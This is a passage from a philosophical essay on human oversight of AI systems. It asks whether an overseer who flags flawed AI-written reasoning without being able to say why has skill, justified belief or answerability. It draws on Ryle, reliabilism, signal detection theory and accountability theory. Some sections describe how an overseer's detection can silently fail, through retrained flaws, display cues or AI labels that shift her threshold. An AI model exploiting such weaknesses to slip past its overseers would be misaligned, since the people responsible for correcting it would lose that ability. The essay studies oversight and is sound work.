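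An overseer can do the same with an alarm. When she points to a manuscript and says "that is going to be trouble", she puts her judgement into words, and a later test can show whether it was right. If articulacy requires only this, she is articulate.

However, people learn much less from the overseer's sentence than from the expert's. A tennis player who says "this is the way" is demonstrating a stroke that others can watch, copy and compare with their own. When the overseer says "that", she may be pointing to two hundred pages, and her hearers learn her verdict but nothing about the fault.

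Her sentence is also usually false, since 49 of the 65 pieces she flags are sound. This is awkward for intellectualists, because Stanley and Williamson define skill as a disposition to gain the knowledge that guides an activity. In their example, a trained detective knows whether the suspect is lying. The overseer does not know whether a piece is flawed, but if testing takes little effort, she can know that a flagged piece is worth testing. Stanley and Williamson could therefore call her skilled at choosing pieces to test, but probably not at telling which ones are flawed.

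A 2007 paper, *How do we know how?*, identifies a problem with counting so much as factual knowledge. If contemplating a proposition is demanding, many clear cases of knowing-how do not qualify as factual knowledge, and if it is undemanding, factual knowledge stops being a distinct category. Anyone can point at a manuscript and say "that is going to be trouble". The overseer differs from someone guessing because her alarms coincide with real flaws much more often than chance would allow.

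Even a good record may not be enough for knowing how. Katherine Hawley describes Susie, who annoys Joe whenever she tries to. Susie thinks her smoking annoys him, but he is actually annoyed by the way she taps the cigarette packet. Hawley denies that Susie knows how to annoy Joe, because she is wrong about how she does it. An overseer who believed she was sensing gaps in the logic, when she was really reacting to clumsy notation, would be in Susie's position. She is safer from this objection if she admits that she does not know what makes her suspicious.

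### Habit or skill

Ryle distinguishes skill from drill. A trainer can drill a circus seal to perform complicated tricks, and a sergeant can drill a recruit to march, but neither performance requires intelligence. When the recruit learns to shoot and read maps, he learns to judge his own performance, avoid or correct his mistakes, and go on teaching himself. We can apply this test to the overseer by asking whether she corrects herself, adapts to new kinds of error and improves with practice.

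An overseer corrects herself if she sometimes withdraws an alarm before anyone has tested the piece, and the pieces she clears this way turn out to be sound more often than the others she flagged. Stanley and Williamson cite Peter Railton's account of being guided by a norm, which includes being disposed to notice departures from it, feel discomfort at them and try to correct them. An overseer who feels this discomfort at her own bad calls has more than a reflex.

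A change in the AI system's flaws would test whether she adapts. Suppose the flaws were mostly missing cases before retraining and are mostly terms whose meaning shifts between sections afterward. If she still catches 80% of them while flagging 5% of sound pieces, she has probably learned something general about bad reasoning. If she catches only 5%, the same rate at which she flags sound pieces, she is doing no better than chance, and her old success depended on some sign that came with the old flaws.

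Stanley and Williamson claim that intellectualism predicts such flexibility, because a skilled person gains new knowledge in each situation, such as that *this* defender will fall for a feint *now*. The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews doubts that flexibility is only a matter of applying knowledge, since an expert often has to decide on the spot what to do next, but flexibility is evidence of skill on either view.

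A higher hit rate does not always mean that the overseer has improved. If she flagged 200 pieces in the next batch of 1,000 and caught 18 of the 20 flaws, her hit rate would rise, but so would her false-alarm rate, from 5% to nearly 19%, and she might simply have become more nervous. If she caught 18 flaws while still flagging about 65 pieces, she would be getting better at telling flawed from sound. Cricket batsmen improve in this second way. A fast ball travels at up to 160 kilometres an hour, and advanced players begin to judge its path from the bowler's arm before he lets go, which they do better than novices. Batsmen soon find out where the ball went, but the overseer has nothing to learn from if nobody tells her which of her alarms were right.

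In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), Ryle considers how we would find out whether a boy who has tied a granny knot by mistake knows how to tie a reef knot. We would ask whether someone taught him, whether he usually gets it right, and whether he can detect and correct other people's mistakes in tying it. Ryle offers these as alternative kinds of evidence, so although the overseer can detect mistakes but not correct them, this does not prove that she lacks the skill. But he thought that a skill shows itself in many different ways, and hers shows itself mainly in detecting mistakes.

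The overseer also could not have produced the reasoning that she judges, whereas the boy can tie the knot, but this difference need not matter. Noë describes a pianist who has lost her arms and remains an expert judge of playing. He insists that her judgement does not count as knowing how to play, which implies that judging and playing are separate abilities. The overseer may likewise be able to judge reasoning that she could not produce.

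### Whether such a skill is understanding

If the overseer passes these tests, her defenders might appeal to Alison Hills to argue that she understands. Hills says that a person who grasps why something is so has "a set of abilities or practical know how". But her claim that understanding involves knowing-how does not imply that all knowing-how is understanding. The overseer lacks several of the abilities on Hills's list, and having a different ability does not make up for them.

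Emily Sullivan's *Understanding: Not Know-How* (2018) also denies that understanding is a kind of practical knowing-how, using Hills's own list of six abilities to make the case. Sullivan distinguishes automatic abilities (seeing that a traffic light is red), abilities that involve judgement (weighing evidence), and bodily abilities (centring clay on a potter's wheel). No number of instructional videos can guarantee that someone will acquire a bodily ability. She argues that Hills's six abilities require only the perception and judgement that ordinary factual knowledge already depends on. A person can understand why a potter must centre the clay without being able to do it.

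One of her examples resembles the overseer's case. A good detective has a "feel" for which sources he can trust, which he has refined over years and uses without conscious thought. This is an impressive skill, but it gives him only knowledge *that* a source is reliable. By the same reasoning, the overseer's feel could at best give her knowledge that a piece is flawed, without an understanding of why.

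A follower of Ryle can object that Sullivan draws knowing-how too narrowly. Pottery is one example, but Ryle's own include arguing, making jokes and conducting battles, and he thought that factual knowledge itself depends on knowing-how. He describes a man who can recite the distance from Oxford to Henley but, when told how far Nettlebed is from Henley, cannot work out how far Nettlebed is from Oxford. Ryle says this man no longer really knows the distance from Oxford to Henley. Sullivan allows that ordinary knowledge may involve more than we usually think, but replies that understanding would still belong with ordinary knowledge. The objection therefore matters little for the overseer, because even if we call the detective's feel knowing-how, it does not tell him why a source is unreliable.

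Noë's view gives more support to those who say the overseer understands. He thinks that practical abilities are "a type of understanding", because they allow people to find significance where others find none. A surfer looking at a calm horizon sees, from signs a non-surfer would miss, that he has to move to catch the next wave, and he knows what to do and where to go. The overseer would be more like him if she could sense which section to test first or which specialist should look at it. But she knows only that she should stop the piece, so on Noë's view she may understand a little, but much less than the surfer.

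### What each camp implies for the overseer

The overseer's inability to explain herself gives anti-intellectualists no reason to disqualify her. For Ryle, giving good advice about how to behave requires more than knowing how to behave, including the abilities to abstract and to express oneself, and the same seems true of explaining why one raised an alarm. But he also held that when people know how to do something, it is always possible "in principle, if not in practice" to explain why they tend to succeed. Somebody else could supply that explanation. If investigators found that she was reacting to the length of the manuscripts, and that longer ones happened to contain more flaws, her defenders could no longer say that she knows how to recognise bad reasoning.

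Intellectualists do not have to disqualify her either, since she can know that a piece is worth testing without being able to say what is wrong with it. But they require her to know something, so they have more reason than Ryle to care about calibration. If she treats every alarm as near-certain proof of a flaw, she is acting on a belief that is false three times out of four, and on Stanley and Williamson's account an action shows skill only if knowledge guides it.

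Neither camp, then, treats the overseer's inability to explain as decisive, although both recognise that explanations are useful. Stanley says that being aware of how one does something helps one teach others and correct oneself when an obstacle appears. Ryle called maxims "banisters for toddlers", helpful to people who are still learning. Without any maxims to pass on, the overseer could train a successor only by giving him pieces to judge and then telling him which were flawed. And if her hit rate fell after the developers retrained the system, she would not know what to change.

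## The view that reliability is enough

We trust a thermometer because its readings match the temperature, and some philosophers think we can trust human beliefs for much the same reason. Reliabilists hold that a belief is justified if the person formed it in a way that usually leads to the truth, whether or not she can say what that way is or why it works. If they are right, the overseer's defenders need only show that her judgments are correct often enough, even if she doesn't grasp why a piece fails and her skill isn't a kind of understanding.

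### Thermometers and reliable processes

The comparison with a thermometer comes from David Armstrong, who used it in 1973 to explain non-inferential knowledge, which a person has not worked out from other things she knows. Just as a good thermometer reliably indicates the temperature, such knowledge is a belief that reliably indicates the truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) counts Armstrong among the forerunners of the best-known version of reliabilism, which Alvin Goldman set out in "What Is Justified Belief?" (1979).

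Goldman thought that whether a belief is justified depends on how the person came to hold it. Suppose Arthur has good grounds for believing two things, and a third follows from them. He comes to believe the third, but only because he hopes it is true. His belief is unjustified, although he had good grounds for it all along. Wishful thinking, confused reasoning and guesswork mostly lead to false beliefs, whereas perception, memory and careful reasoning mostly lead to true ones. Goldman drew two rules from this:

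- If a reliable process produced a belief without drawing on other beliefs, the belief is justified.
- If the process drew on other beliefs, the new belief is justified provided that the old ones were, and that the process usually leads from true beliefs to true beliefs.

The first rule lets a chain of reasons end. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilism* points out, requiring every belief to be supported by another leads to a regress, and Goldman's basic beliefs need no support from other beliefs. The story of Lewis Carroll's pupil showed that the overseer's critics have to stop asking for reasons somewhere, and a reliabilist can stop at the process that produced the overseer's alarm.

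Goldman left it vague how often a process must be right, but the Stanford Encyclopedia puts the minimum well above half. When the overseer flags a piece and believes that it is flawed, she is right 16 times out of 65, so her belief is unjustified even on Goldman's account, which seemed the most favourable to her. As with intellectualism, she has a stronger case if she claims only that a flagged piece is worth testing.

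The share of true beliefs is also a strange measure of an overseer. If we count all her verdicts, including the passes, she is right about 947 pieces in 1,000, while the reviewer who approves everything is right about 980. By this measure, the reviewer who catches no flaws is more reliable than the overseer who catches sixteen out of twenty.

The AI system's own work is also sound 98% of the time, which is more often than her verdicts on it are right. Sterz and colleagues mention a related irony, that people often oversee systems that were supposed to overcome human imperfections. But she can be useful without being more accurate than the system, as long as she is suspicious in the right places.

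### Oversight as signal detection

In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) offer a better measure. They argue that effective oversight depends on reliably detecting errors, meaning both inaccurate and unfair outputs, and propose studying it with signal detection theory. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, the theory applies whenever people judge from noisy evidence, such as when deciding whether a faint stimulus was present or whether a defendant is guilty. It separates sensitivity, another term for discrimination, from response bias, which is how readily an overseer reports an error given the evidence she perceives.

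To see how the separation works, suppose that every piece makes the overseer uneasy to some degree. Flawed pieces make her more uneasy on average, but the two ranges overlap, and she raises an alarm whenever her unease passes a threshold. Sensitivity, written *d′*, is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations. If her unease follows a bell curve of the same width for both groups, we can work it out from her hit rate *H* and false-alarm rate *F*:

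*d′* = z(*H*) − z(*F*)

Here z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. With a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, her *d′* is about 2.5. Someone who guesses has a *d′* of zero.

This lets us tell whether an overseer's judgement has improved or she has only become quicker to flag. In the previous section, the overseer flagged 200 pieces in a later batch and caught 18 of the 20 flaws. If she had only lowered her threshold, a hit rate of 90% would have come with about 112 false alarms. She raised 182, so although she caught more flaws than before, her *d′* fell to about 2.2, which means she had become slightly worse at telling flawed pieces from sound ones.

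The theory also shows where the threshold should be. Her 65 vetoes roughly break even if a missed flaw is three times as bad as a lost sound piece. If she vetoed only the twenty or so pieces that worried her most, around eleven would be flawed, and her vetoes would do much more good than harm. Her present threshold is the best one only if a missed flaw is about eighteen times as bad as a lost sound piece. To move it sensibly, she has to be able to say which alarms are stronger, so an overseer whose alarms are all or nothing loses much of the benefit.

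Other people can change her threshold without her noticing. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues that an AI system's recommendations change how much evidence people think is enough, and so which errors they make. Systems that instead help people weigh hypotheses leave the threshold roughly where it would be without AI. If the overseer's software began to mark each piece as "verified", she might need to feel much more uneasy before she flagged one. Her hit rate would then fall, even though she was as sensitive as before.

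Unfairness is harder to score than inaccuracy. Langer, Baum and Schlicker point out that researchers must choose a standard of fairness before they can say whether a person detected unfairness. The example of the thousand pieces skips this step by assuming a test that identifies the flaws. An overseer might have a high hit rate by one standard of fairness and a low one by another, and her reliability doesn't show which standard to use.

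Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, build this approach into a general framework for oversight. They judge oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, and they treat monitoring as signal detection, in which overseers gather cues until the evidence warrants stepping in. This requires that the relevant cues be available and that the overseer notice them and interpret them correctly. The overseer in the example notices cues well, but her interpretation is less complete. Gaube and colleagues want overseers to judge both how likely a problem is and how serious it is, and an alarm conveys little about seriousness.

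They also describe three increasingly demanding ways for oversight to be effective. The least demanding is handover, where a person takes over when the system fails. The second is detecting errors, and the third is synergy, where person and system together do better than either alone. The overseer doesn't fit this order, because she detects errors in work that she could never take over.

The framework still gives her a role. Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into layers, and someone who watches outputs as they appear can alert the developers to a risk she cannot deal with, so that they can investigate. But under their template, overseers also record the rationale for their decisions, for accountability and audit. So although Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by its results, they don't treat reliability as all that matters.

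### Four clairvoyants and a man with a thermometer in his head

The standard objection to reliabilism is that a person can be reliable and still not be justified in believing what she does. Laurence BonJour made it in 1980 with four imaginary clairvoyants. Each has a reliable power, which one day leads them to believe, correctly, that the President is in New York City. On a simple reading of Goldman, all four beliefs are justified, but BonJour thought that none of them was.

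- **Samantha** has strong evidence that the President is in Washington, including news reports and apparently live television pictures, which are part of an official hoax. She ignores it all because she believes, for no reason, that she is clairvoyant. The case is meant to show that reliability does not excuse someone who disregards evidence against a particular belief. An overseer would be like Samantha if she kept insisting that a manuscript was flawed after three specialists had checked it and found nothing, even if all three had missed the flaw.
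- **Casper** has often tried to check his clairvoyant beliefs, and each time they have seemed to be false. He trusts his power anyway. Here the evidence is against the person's own ability. His counterpart is an overseer who ignores a terrible score, when the truth is that the test used to score her was faulty.
- **Maud** has friends who have given her a mass of apparently good scientific evidence that nobody can be clairvoyant, and she takes no notice. Her counterpart has read convincing research showing that people cannot sense flaws in reasoning they cannot follow, and goes on vetoing without a second thought.
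- **Norman** has no evidence for or against clairvoyance, or for or against having it himself. The belief about the President simply comes to him.

Norman is the important case because he isn't ignoring any evidence. BonJour argues that, from Norman's own perspective, it is an accident that his belief is true. The overseer is in the same position on her first day, when some manuscripts strike her as wrong but nobody has checked whether such feelings of hers are reliable.

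Keith Lehrer used Armstrong's comparison against him in a 1990 example. A surgeon implants a tiny device in the head of a man called Truetemp without telling him. The device measures the temperature and gives him accurate thoughts about it. He thinks that it is 104 degrees, and it is, but he has never checked these thoughts and has no idea why they occur to him. Lehrer says that Truetemp has correct information but does not know the temperature, even though he now contains a thermometer.

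An overseer could be in Truetemp's position. Suppose her review software runs an automatic checker, and a fault in the display makes the page flicker slightly whenever the checker finds an anomaly. She reacts to the flicker without being aware of it, and mistakes her unease for a response to the argument. She would catch as many flaws as if she were responding to the argument itself. Her employer would still want to know about the flicker, because her hit rate would collapse as soon as someone repaired the display.

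These cases are about knowledge and justification, but an unexplained veto stops a bad piece whether or not the overseer is justified. Someone who cares only about reducing risk can therefore accept BonJour and Lehrer's point. But Sterz and colleagues require an overseer to have sufficient knowledge of her situation. If a reliable person can lack knowledge, as Norman does, then good results alone don't show that an overseer meets this condition.

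### How reliabilists reply

Goldman's 1979 paper already added a condition: a reliable process justifies a belief only if the person had no other reliable process available that would have led her to give it up. Samantha could have weighed the news reports, Casper could have learned from his failures, and Maud could have listened to the scientists, so their beliefs are unjustified. Norman's case is harder. Goldman later argued that Norman should have reasoned that if he were clairvoyant, he would have noticed some sign of it by now, and so he probably wasn't. This argument works less well if Norman has had the power for only a day.

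Under this condition, whether the overseer's belief is justified depends partly on which tests are available to her. If she can run a test that would show that a piece is sound, her alarm alone does not justify her in continuing to believe that the piece is flawed. If no test exists, the condition adds no further requirement. Tests are scarcest for superhuman reasoning, so the condition is least demanding in the case that most worries critics.

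Another reply explains why Norman seems unjustified without agreeing that he is. On Goldman's later theory, people keep mental lists of approved and disapproved ways of forming beliefs, based on how well each has worked in the world they know. Clairvoyance resembles extra-sensory perception, which is on most people's disapproved list, so they refuse to call Norman's belief justified even when told that he is reliable. Hunches are probably on the same list, since Goldman gives mere hunches as an example of a faulty process. That would explain why a manager might dismiss the overseer's alarms before looking at any numbers. It also suggests that a good track record would change the manager's mind.

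Jack Lyons agrees that reliability is not enough and adds a condition about the ability's origin. He holds that a belief that does not rest on inference is justified only if it comes from a "primal system", such as one of our senses. The person cannot observe the reasoning inside such a system, which develops through a combination of learning and innate constraints. Readers of BonJour's story are likely to imagine that Norman's power appeared overnight, perhaps after an encounter with radioactive waste, and Truetemp's came from a surgeon. The overseer comes closer than either to meeting Lyons's condition if her sense for bad proofs grew out of years of reading. She also cannot see how it works, as the condition requires, but it is less clear that anything innate shapes it.

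Ernest Sosa replies that there are two grades of knowledge. Someone has animal knowledge when her belief is true because of her competence, as an archer's shot may hit the target because of his skill rather than a lucky gust. She has reflective knowledge when she also has a well-founded view of how reliable that competence is. Norman could have animal knowledge without reflective knowledge, which explains why both sides seem partly right about him. An overseer might have animal knowledge about some of the sixteen flawed pieces, although a process that is wrong three times in four may be too unreliable even for that. An institution would like her to have reflective knowledge, and she can't get that by having more alarms.

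Beddor (2026), in *Reliabilism and its Rivals*, expresses "cautious optimism" about reliabilism. He reviews the objections that reliability is unnecessary for justification, that it is insufficient, and that nobody can say precisely what a reliably formed belief is. He concludes that several of these problems come from features of the early theories that reliabilists can drop. He proposes combining reliabilism with its main rival, evidentialism, which holds that a belief is justified if the person's total evidence supports it. He thinks many existing combinations either leave the problems unsolved or give up what made reliabilism attractive, and he sketches two that he considers more promising.

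If even a sympathetic survey finds that reliabilism needs some help from evidence, the overseer's defenders should look for evidence as well as a good hit rate.

### What a track record adds

Once somebody tests the thousand pieces and shows the overseer the results, she is no longer like Norman. She now has a second-order reason for her alarms, meaning a reason to trust the source of a belief. Her reason is that about a quarter of the pieces that make her feel this way have turned out to be flawed. A first-order reason would bear directly on whether the belief is true, for example that step 40 divides by zero.

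This reason satisfies both sides, as long as she claims no more than it supports. She is justified in believing that she feels an alarm and that a quarter of her alarms have been right. Under Goldman's second rule, she can infer from these beliefs that this piece has about a one-in-four chance of being flawed. BonJour could not object either, because she could state the whole argument herself.

Her institution's reason to rely on her alarms does not depend on her having one. Suppose a manager scores her alarms and never tells her the results. She is still in Norman's position, but the manager is entitled to hold the pieces she flags, just as he would act on a thermometer he had checked. Before anyone scored her, she was just as good, but nobody was justified in relying on her. The manager could not have told her apart from a colleague who picks 65 pieces at random and catches one or two flaws.

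A record this small leaves a good deal of doubt. The batch contained only twenty flawed pieces, so the 95% confidence interval for her 80% hit rate runs from about 58% to 92%. The interval for the share of her alarms that are correct, which was 25%, runs from about 16% to 36%. An honest institution would quote these ranges along with the percentages. Getting a better record costs money, and Langer, Lazar and Baum, in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, describe the difficulty of choosing between cheap checklists that may not work and expensive tests with real overseers.

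An overseer can also lose her ability to spot flaws and still have a good record. Suppose two overseers have identical records, and developers then retrain the system that one of them watches so that its flaws no longer make her suspicious. Neither overseer notices a change. A simple reliabilist has to say that only one of them is now justified, although neither could tell which. This resembles the new evil demon problem, in which a demon gives people experiences exactly like ours, but false. Their beliefs come from unreliable processes, yet those beliefs seem as reasonable as our own. Beddor writes that reliabilism makes justification partly a matter of luck, and many of its critics cannot accept that.

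Norman is reliable but has no evidence of it, whereas the overseer with the retrained system has evidence of a reliability she has lost. The evidence seems to matter more for blame. It would be unfair to blame her on the first morning for trusting a good record, but fair to blame someone who vetoed work for years without ever asking for a score. Only reliability matters for keeping flawed work out of use, which is why a record needs renewing.

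### Why not everyone can be a thermometer

Robert Brandom argued in 1998 that reliability without reasons can exist only against a background of people who do have reasons. He noted that a person who knows she is reliable can offer her reliability as a reason, so reliabilism adds something new only in the case of people who are reliable and convinced of their judgments but do not believe they are reliable. Brandom calls them super blindsighted, after people with blindsight, who can respond to objects they deny seeing. In his example, a chicken-sexer thinks she sorts chicks by sight, but tests show that she does it by smell.

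Brandom grants that such a chicken-sexer knows the sex of the chick. Katherine Hawley is less generous about Susie. She holds that Susie does not know how to annoy Joe, because Susie is wrong about what annoys him. The two judgements are compatible, since the chicken-sexer might know which chicks are male without knowing how she tells.

Brandom then asks us to imagine a community whose members respond correctly to things around them, but can never recognise anyone, themselves included, as reliable. In his view, to have a belief, a person must be able to draw conclusions from it and defend it when challenged. Members of this community could never treat anybody's response as a reason, and would respond to things only as thermometers do, without having beliefs. So although people can be reliable without having reasons for particular beliefs, they cannot lack reasons for all of them.

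Brandom's argument is about what it takes to have beliefs at all, and no institution is in danger of losing that ability. But a similar point applies in practice, because somebody has to establish, by some means other than an alarm, which of the thousand pieces were flawed. If every reviewer worked by alarm alone, they could compare their alarms with one another, but they might all share the same blind spot. A few people who can check some of the work, or a computer that can, would be enough to score many overseers who cannot. As AI reasoning becomes harder to follow, there may be fewer independent checks while more overseers depend on them.

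Brandom also concluded that knowledge without reasons is rare, limited to "fringe phenomena". Freedman (2008), in *Traumatic Blocking and Brandom's Oversight*, accepts his argument about the community but rejects this conclusion. Her main example is a survivor of sexual abuse who never lets herself be left alone with her father. The woman is sure that he is dangerous but can't say why, because she cannot recall what he did. Freedman holds that the woman knows he is dangerous, and that such knowledge must be widespread because sexual violence is widespread.

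Although no one could be super blindsighted about everything, many people could each be super blindsighted about something, and Brandom's argument gives no reason to think that such people are few. Freedman's example depends on psychological accounts of blocked memory that she acknowledges are disputed, although she thinks her point holds whichever of them is right. Her evidence that survivors' beliefs are reliable consists mostly of figures on how common sexual violence is. Those figures support a general belief that the world is unsafe better than they support a suspicion of one particular man.

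Freedman says that even when a person cannot defend her belief, others can still use it as a premise, as they would a thermometer's reading. This is what the manager does with a secret score. She also notes that survivors often doubt themselves because the people around them dismiss what they say. Similarly, an overseer whose colleagues laugh at hunches may stop reporting hers, and the score will then understate how much she notices. Freedman ends by suggesting that giving reasons may matter more for ethics than for knowledge, as part of what responsible people owe one another. The next position starts from that claim.

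### Which cases count

A hit rate or a share of correct alarms is a rate over some class of cases, and any single alarm belongs to many classes. Beddor describes a man who sees a dog outside his window. The process that produced his belief might be classed as vision, or vision of a dog, or vision of an animate creature in good light on a Tuesday afternoon. Each may be reliable to a different degree, and reliabilism includes no rule for choosing among them. Philosophers call this the generality problem.

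Suppose that someone sorts the overseer's 65 alarms by subject and length:

| Class of alarms | Alarms | Correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| All alarms | 65 | 16 | 25% |
| Algebra | 25 | 13 | 52% |
| Geometry | 40 | 3 | 8% |
| Geometry, over 100 pages | 5 | 2 | 40% |

She now flags a 120-page geometry manuscript. Her alarm is 25%, 8% or 40% likely to be correct, depending on which row we use. If we narrow the class to this manuscript alone, the figure becomes 0% or 100%. Goldman wants a process to be right much more than half the time, and her alarms are right at least half the time only in algebra.

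Brandom uses Goldman's example of fake barns to argue against any attempt to base knowledge on objective probabilities. Henry drives through a district full of façades that look just like barns from the road, and he happens to say "That's a barn" of the only real one. He seems not to know that it is a barn, because he would have said the same about the façades. But the district may lie in a county where almost all barns are real, and the county in a state full of façades. Whether Henry is reliable depends on which area we consider, and Brandom thinks the facts about barns don't determine which area to choose.

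Zalabardo (2017) answers in *Inferentialism and knowledge* that the problem does not undermine an account of knowledge as tracking the truth, if we define tracking by conditional probabilities. An overseer's hit rate and false-alarm rate are probabilities of this kind. The first is the probability that she flags a piece given that it is flawed, and the second is the probability that she flags it given that it is sound. Unlike the share of her alarms that are correct, these rates need not change when flaws become rarer. But they can differ from one class of pieces to another. If all four flaws she missed were in geometry, she caught thirteen out of thirteen in algebra and three out of seven in geometry, and her overall hit rate of 80% describes neither subject.

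Unlike philosophers looking for a general theory, an institution can choose a class to suit its purpose. The class must be narrow enough to resemble the next case and large enough to give a stable estimate, and these aims conflict. The five long geometry manuscripts are the most like the new one, but two correct alarms out of five is very weak evidence. Even the figure of 8% for all of geometry has a 95% confidence interval from about 3% to 20%. The institution should also settle on its classes before the results are in, because afterward an overseer who wants to look good, or a manager who wants to ignore her, can usually find a row that suits them.

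Beddor mentions one way to narrow the choice, which is to count only situations normal for the process in question. For the overseer, this would presumably mean output from the version of the system on which she earned her record. If the developers retrain the system, she has no record for the new version, and her institution has to decide whether to keep acting on her alarms while it collects one.

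## The view that an overseer must be able to give reasons

An institution can use an overseer's track record to decide when to act on her alarms, but the record does less for the people her vetoes affect. Suppose she moves to a benefits agency, where an AI system recommends which disability claims to pay, and earns the same record there as she did with the thousand pieces. The system recommends paying one man's claim, but the recommendation makes her uneasy, so she vetoes it and the agency refuses him. When he asks why, she can only cite her record, as she would to the team behind a piece she had blocked.

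That may justify the agency in checking the claim again, but the man still does not know whether he left out a document, she misread his medical history, or she was prejudiced by his name. According to the fourth position, she has failed him even if he is not entitled to the money, because oversight is a relation between people as well as a way of catching errors. A smoke detector can be right about a fire without being responsible to anyone. *Holding others responsible* cites the philosopher Gary Watson's remark that a person is responsible *to* others *for* something.

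### Being open to the question "why?"

Philosophers call a person answerable for something if it makes sense to ask her to justify it. T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) made this idea central to moral responsibility. Smith's *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* (2012) defends a version on which we are answerable for whatever reflects our judgements about reasons, including our intentional actions, most of our beliefs and emotions, and much of what we notice or overlook. Nobody is answerable for her height or her heartbeat, because we can ask what causes them but it makes no sense to ask her to justify them.

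Whether the overseer is answerable for an alarm depends on what produced it. If she was responding to a gap in the argument, the alarm reflects a judgement, even though she can't put it into words. Smith says a person can be answerable without having consciously considered her reasons or remembering them, provided she had some and others can reasonably expect her to defend them. If the overseer was reacting to the flicker of a faulty display, asking her to justify the alarm makes no more sense than asking her to justify her heartbeat. She would still be answerable for the veto, because she chose it.

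But someone can be open to a question without being able to answer it. Smith's view supports the man's right to ask, but the critics need a further argument to show that an overseer who has no answer should not hold the job. The overseer's defenders can also point to the proviso about what others can reasonably expect, since it may be unreasonable to expect anyone to defend reasons that nobody has yet identified.

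One of Smith's examples shows why the question matters anyway. A person may sincerely believe in equality and still find herself treating someone's race as a reason not to trust or hire him. Smith thinks it makes perfect sense to ask her to justify this reaction. The overseer's unease about the benefit claim could have the same source, and she might not be able to tell by examining her own feelings. Her overall record wouldn't settle it either, because the record could be good even if she were nearly always wrong about one group of claimants.

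David Shoemaker denies that people can answer for everything that reflects on them. In an earlier article also called *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, Shoemaker (2011) considers a mother who still cares for her serial-killer son although she judges him to be worthless. He thinks her love reveals something about who she is, even though it would be pointless to ask her to justify it. An overseer's alarms might be similar, in that colleagues could call her perceptive or jumpy without supposing that she could defend any particular alarm.

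Smith, replying to his article, suspects that the mother does have reasons. A woman who gave up her son at birth and never saw him again would probably not feel the same, so the years the mother shared with her son seem to matter to her. Smith concedes that she cannot prove that every emotional attachment rests on reasons, and that no convincing experiment has yet settled whether spontaneous moral reactions contain judgements. It is similarly unclear whether an overseer's alarm rests on reasons she has taken in without noticing.

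Shoemaker also separates answerability from accountability, which he defines as being liable to sanctions for flouting the basic demands of a relationship. In one of his stories, George gives his wife Martha carnations, her least favourite flowers, every anniversary, and she is quietly disappointed. In another, he has several affairs, and she swings a golf club at him. Shoemaker thinks the stories involve two kinds of responsibility, whereas Smith thinks George is answerable in both and has simply done something much worse in the second. If Shoemaker is right, an agency could discipline an overseer for showing contempt for claimants without first deciding whether she is answerable for her alarms.

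A different challenge is that people can answer for what they do without citing reasons in its favour. The main example in *Answerability Without Reasons* (O'Brien 2021) is a woman who means to catch the number 78 bus but starts to board the 550. A bystander who asks "Why aren't you getting on the 78?" is pointing out that she is failing to do what she set out to do, not asking her to list the advantages of the 78. O'Brien concludes that we are answerable for our actions because we hold ourselves to standards for carrying them out.

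On this account, the overseer can explain that she set out to stop every recommendation that alarmed her, and that this one did. Her manager can criticise her if she skipped pages or, because it was nearly lunchtime, passed a recommendation that worried her. But O'Brien is describing a basic kind of answerability, which she distinguishes from moral responsibility. The man who was refused a benefit already accepts that the overseer followed her rule, and wants to know what counted against him.

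### Explaining oneself to a forum

Answerability, as these philosophers use the word, doesn't require an institution, but accountability does in the sense that political scientists usually give it, which applies from here on. Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor, who has to explain and justify her conduct, and a forum, such as a manager, court, auditor or parliament, which can question and judge her.

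The definition also requires that she could face consequences, because without that possibility she merely provides information. Bovens prefers the word "consequences" to "sanctions" because a forum can also reward good conduct, and because ombudsmen often get results without any formal power to punish. He also distinguishes accountability from transparency. If the benefits agency published the overseer's hit rate every month, that would be transparency, but nobody would be holding her to account unless a particular body could question her about it.

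On this definition, the overseer has two roles. Before a review board she is the actor and must explain herself. Towards the developers whose system she monitors, she is closer to being the forum, since Bovens counts a veto among the consequences a forum can impose. His definition requires the actor to explain but does not specify whether the forum must. So a developer who is told only that she rejected a manuscript cannot complain, on these grounds alone, that she has escaped accountability, though he can if nobody is able to question her.

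### What reasons are for

Several arguments support requiring an overseer to give reasons. Writers developed most of them with people's claims in mind, and the arguments apply with different force to an overseer who vetoes an AI system's output.

One argument is that giving reasons shows respect. An official who explains a refusal treats the claimant as somebody who can understand and reply. Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025), in *Better together?*, add that human oversight is supposed to make room for a person's particular circumstances. In their example, a teacher talks to a student who keeps failing and learns that he has an undiagnosed condition or is caring for siblings. A refusal that rests on an unexplained feeling gives the claimant no sign that anyone considered his circumstances.

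Vetoing a mathematical manuscript written by an AI system raises no such concern, unless the system itself can be wronged. The developers may be disappointed, but the overseer has not passed judgement on anyone's life. In the benefits example, the overseer also vetoes an AI output, but her veto denies a man his money. Whether the concern arises depends on whom the veto harms, not on whether a machine produced the output.

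Another argument is that people need to know the reasons for a decision in order to contest it. Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, argues that those affected will regularly need reasons and explanations of how oversight was designed and carried out, because otherwise they can't know when, why and how an overseer failed. He also recommends publishing the results of overseers' performance tests, especially in the public sector. An overseer who works by alarm could easily supply those.

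Developers can sometimes contest a veto without knowing the reason for it. If they can translate a rejected proof into Lean and a computer verifies it, they can show that the proof is sound. The claimant could send in more evidence, but he would have to defend every part of his claim, since he does not know which part she doubted. Where no independent test exists, as with much superhuman reasoning, neither he nor the developers can do much without a reason, and the overseer is least likely to have one in those cases.

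Having to give reasons is also supposed to discipline people's judgment. An official who has to write down why she refused a claim may discover that she has no good grounds, and change her mind. But the requirement can also lead people to invent reasons. Smith discusses the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's argument that people's justifications for their moral attitudes are often rationalisations after the fact. An overseer who doesn't know why a piece of work seems wrong to her, but has to fill in a box marked "reason", may write that step 40 looks weak. If step 40 is fine, the team loses a week on it and may then clear the piece while the real flaw remains at step 90, so it would have been more useful for her to write that she didn't know.

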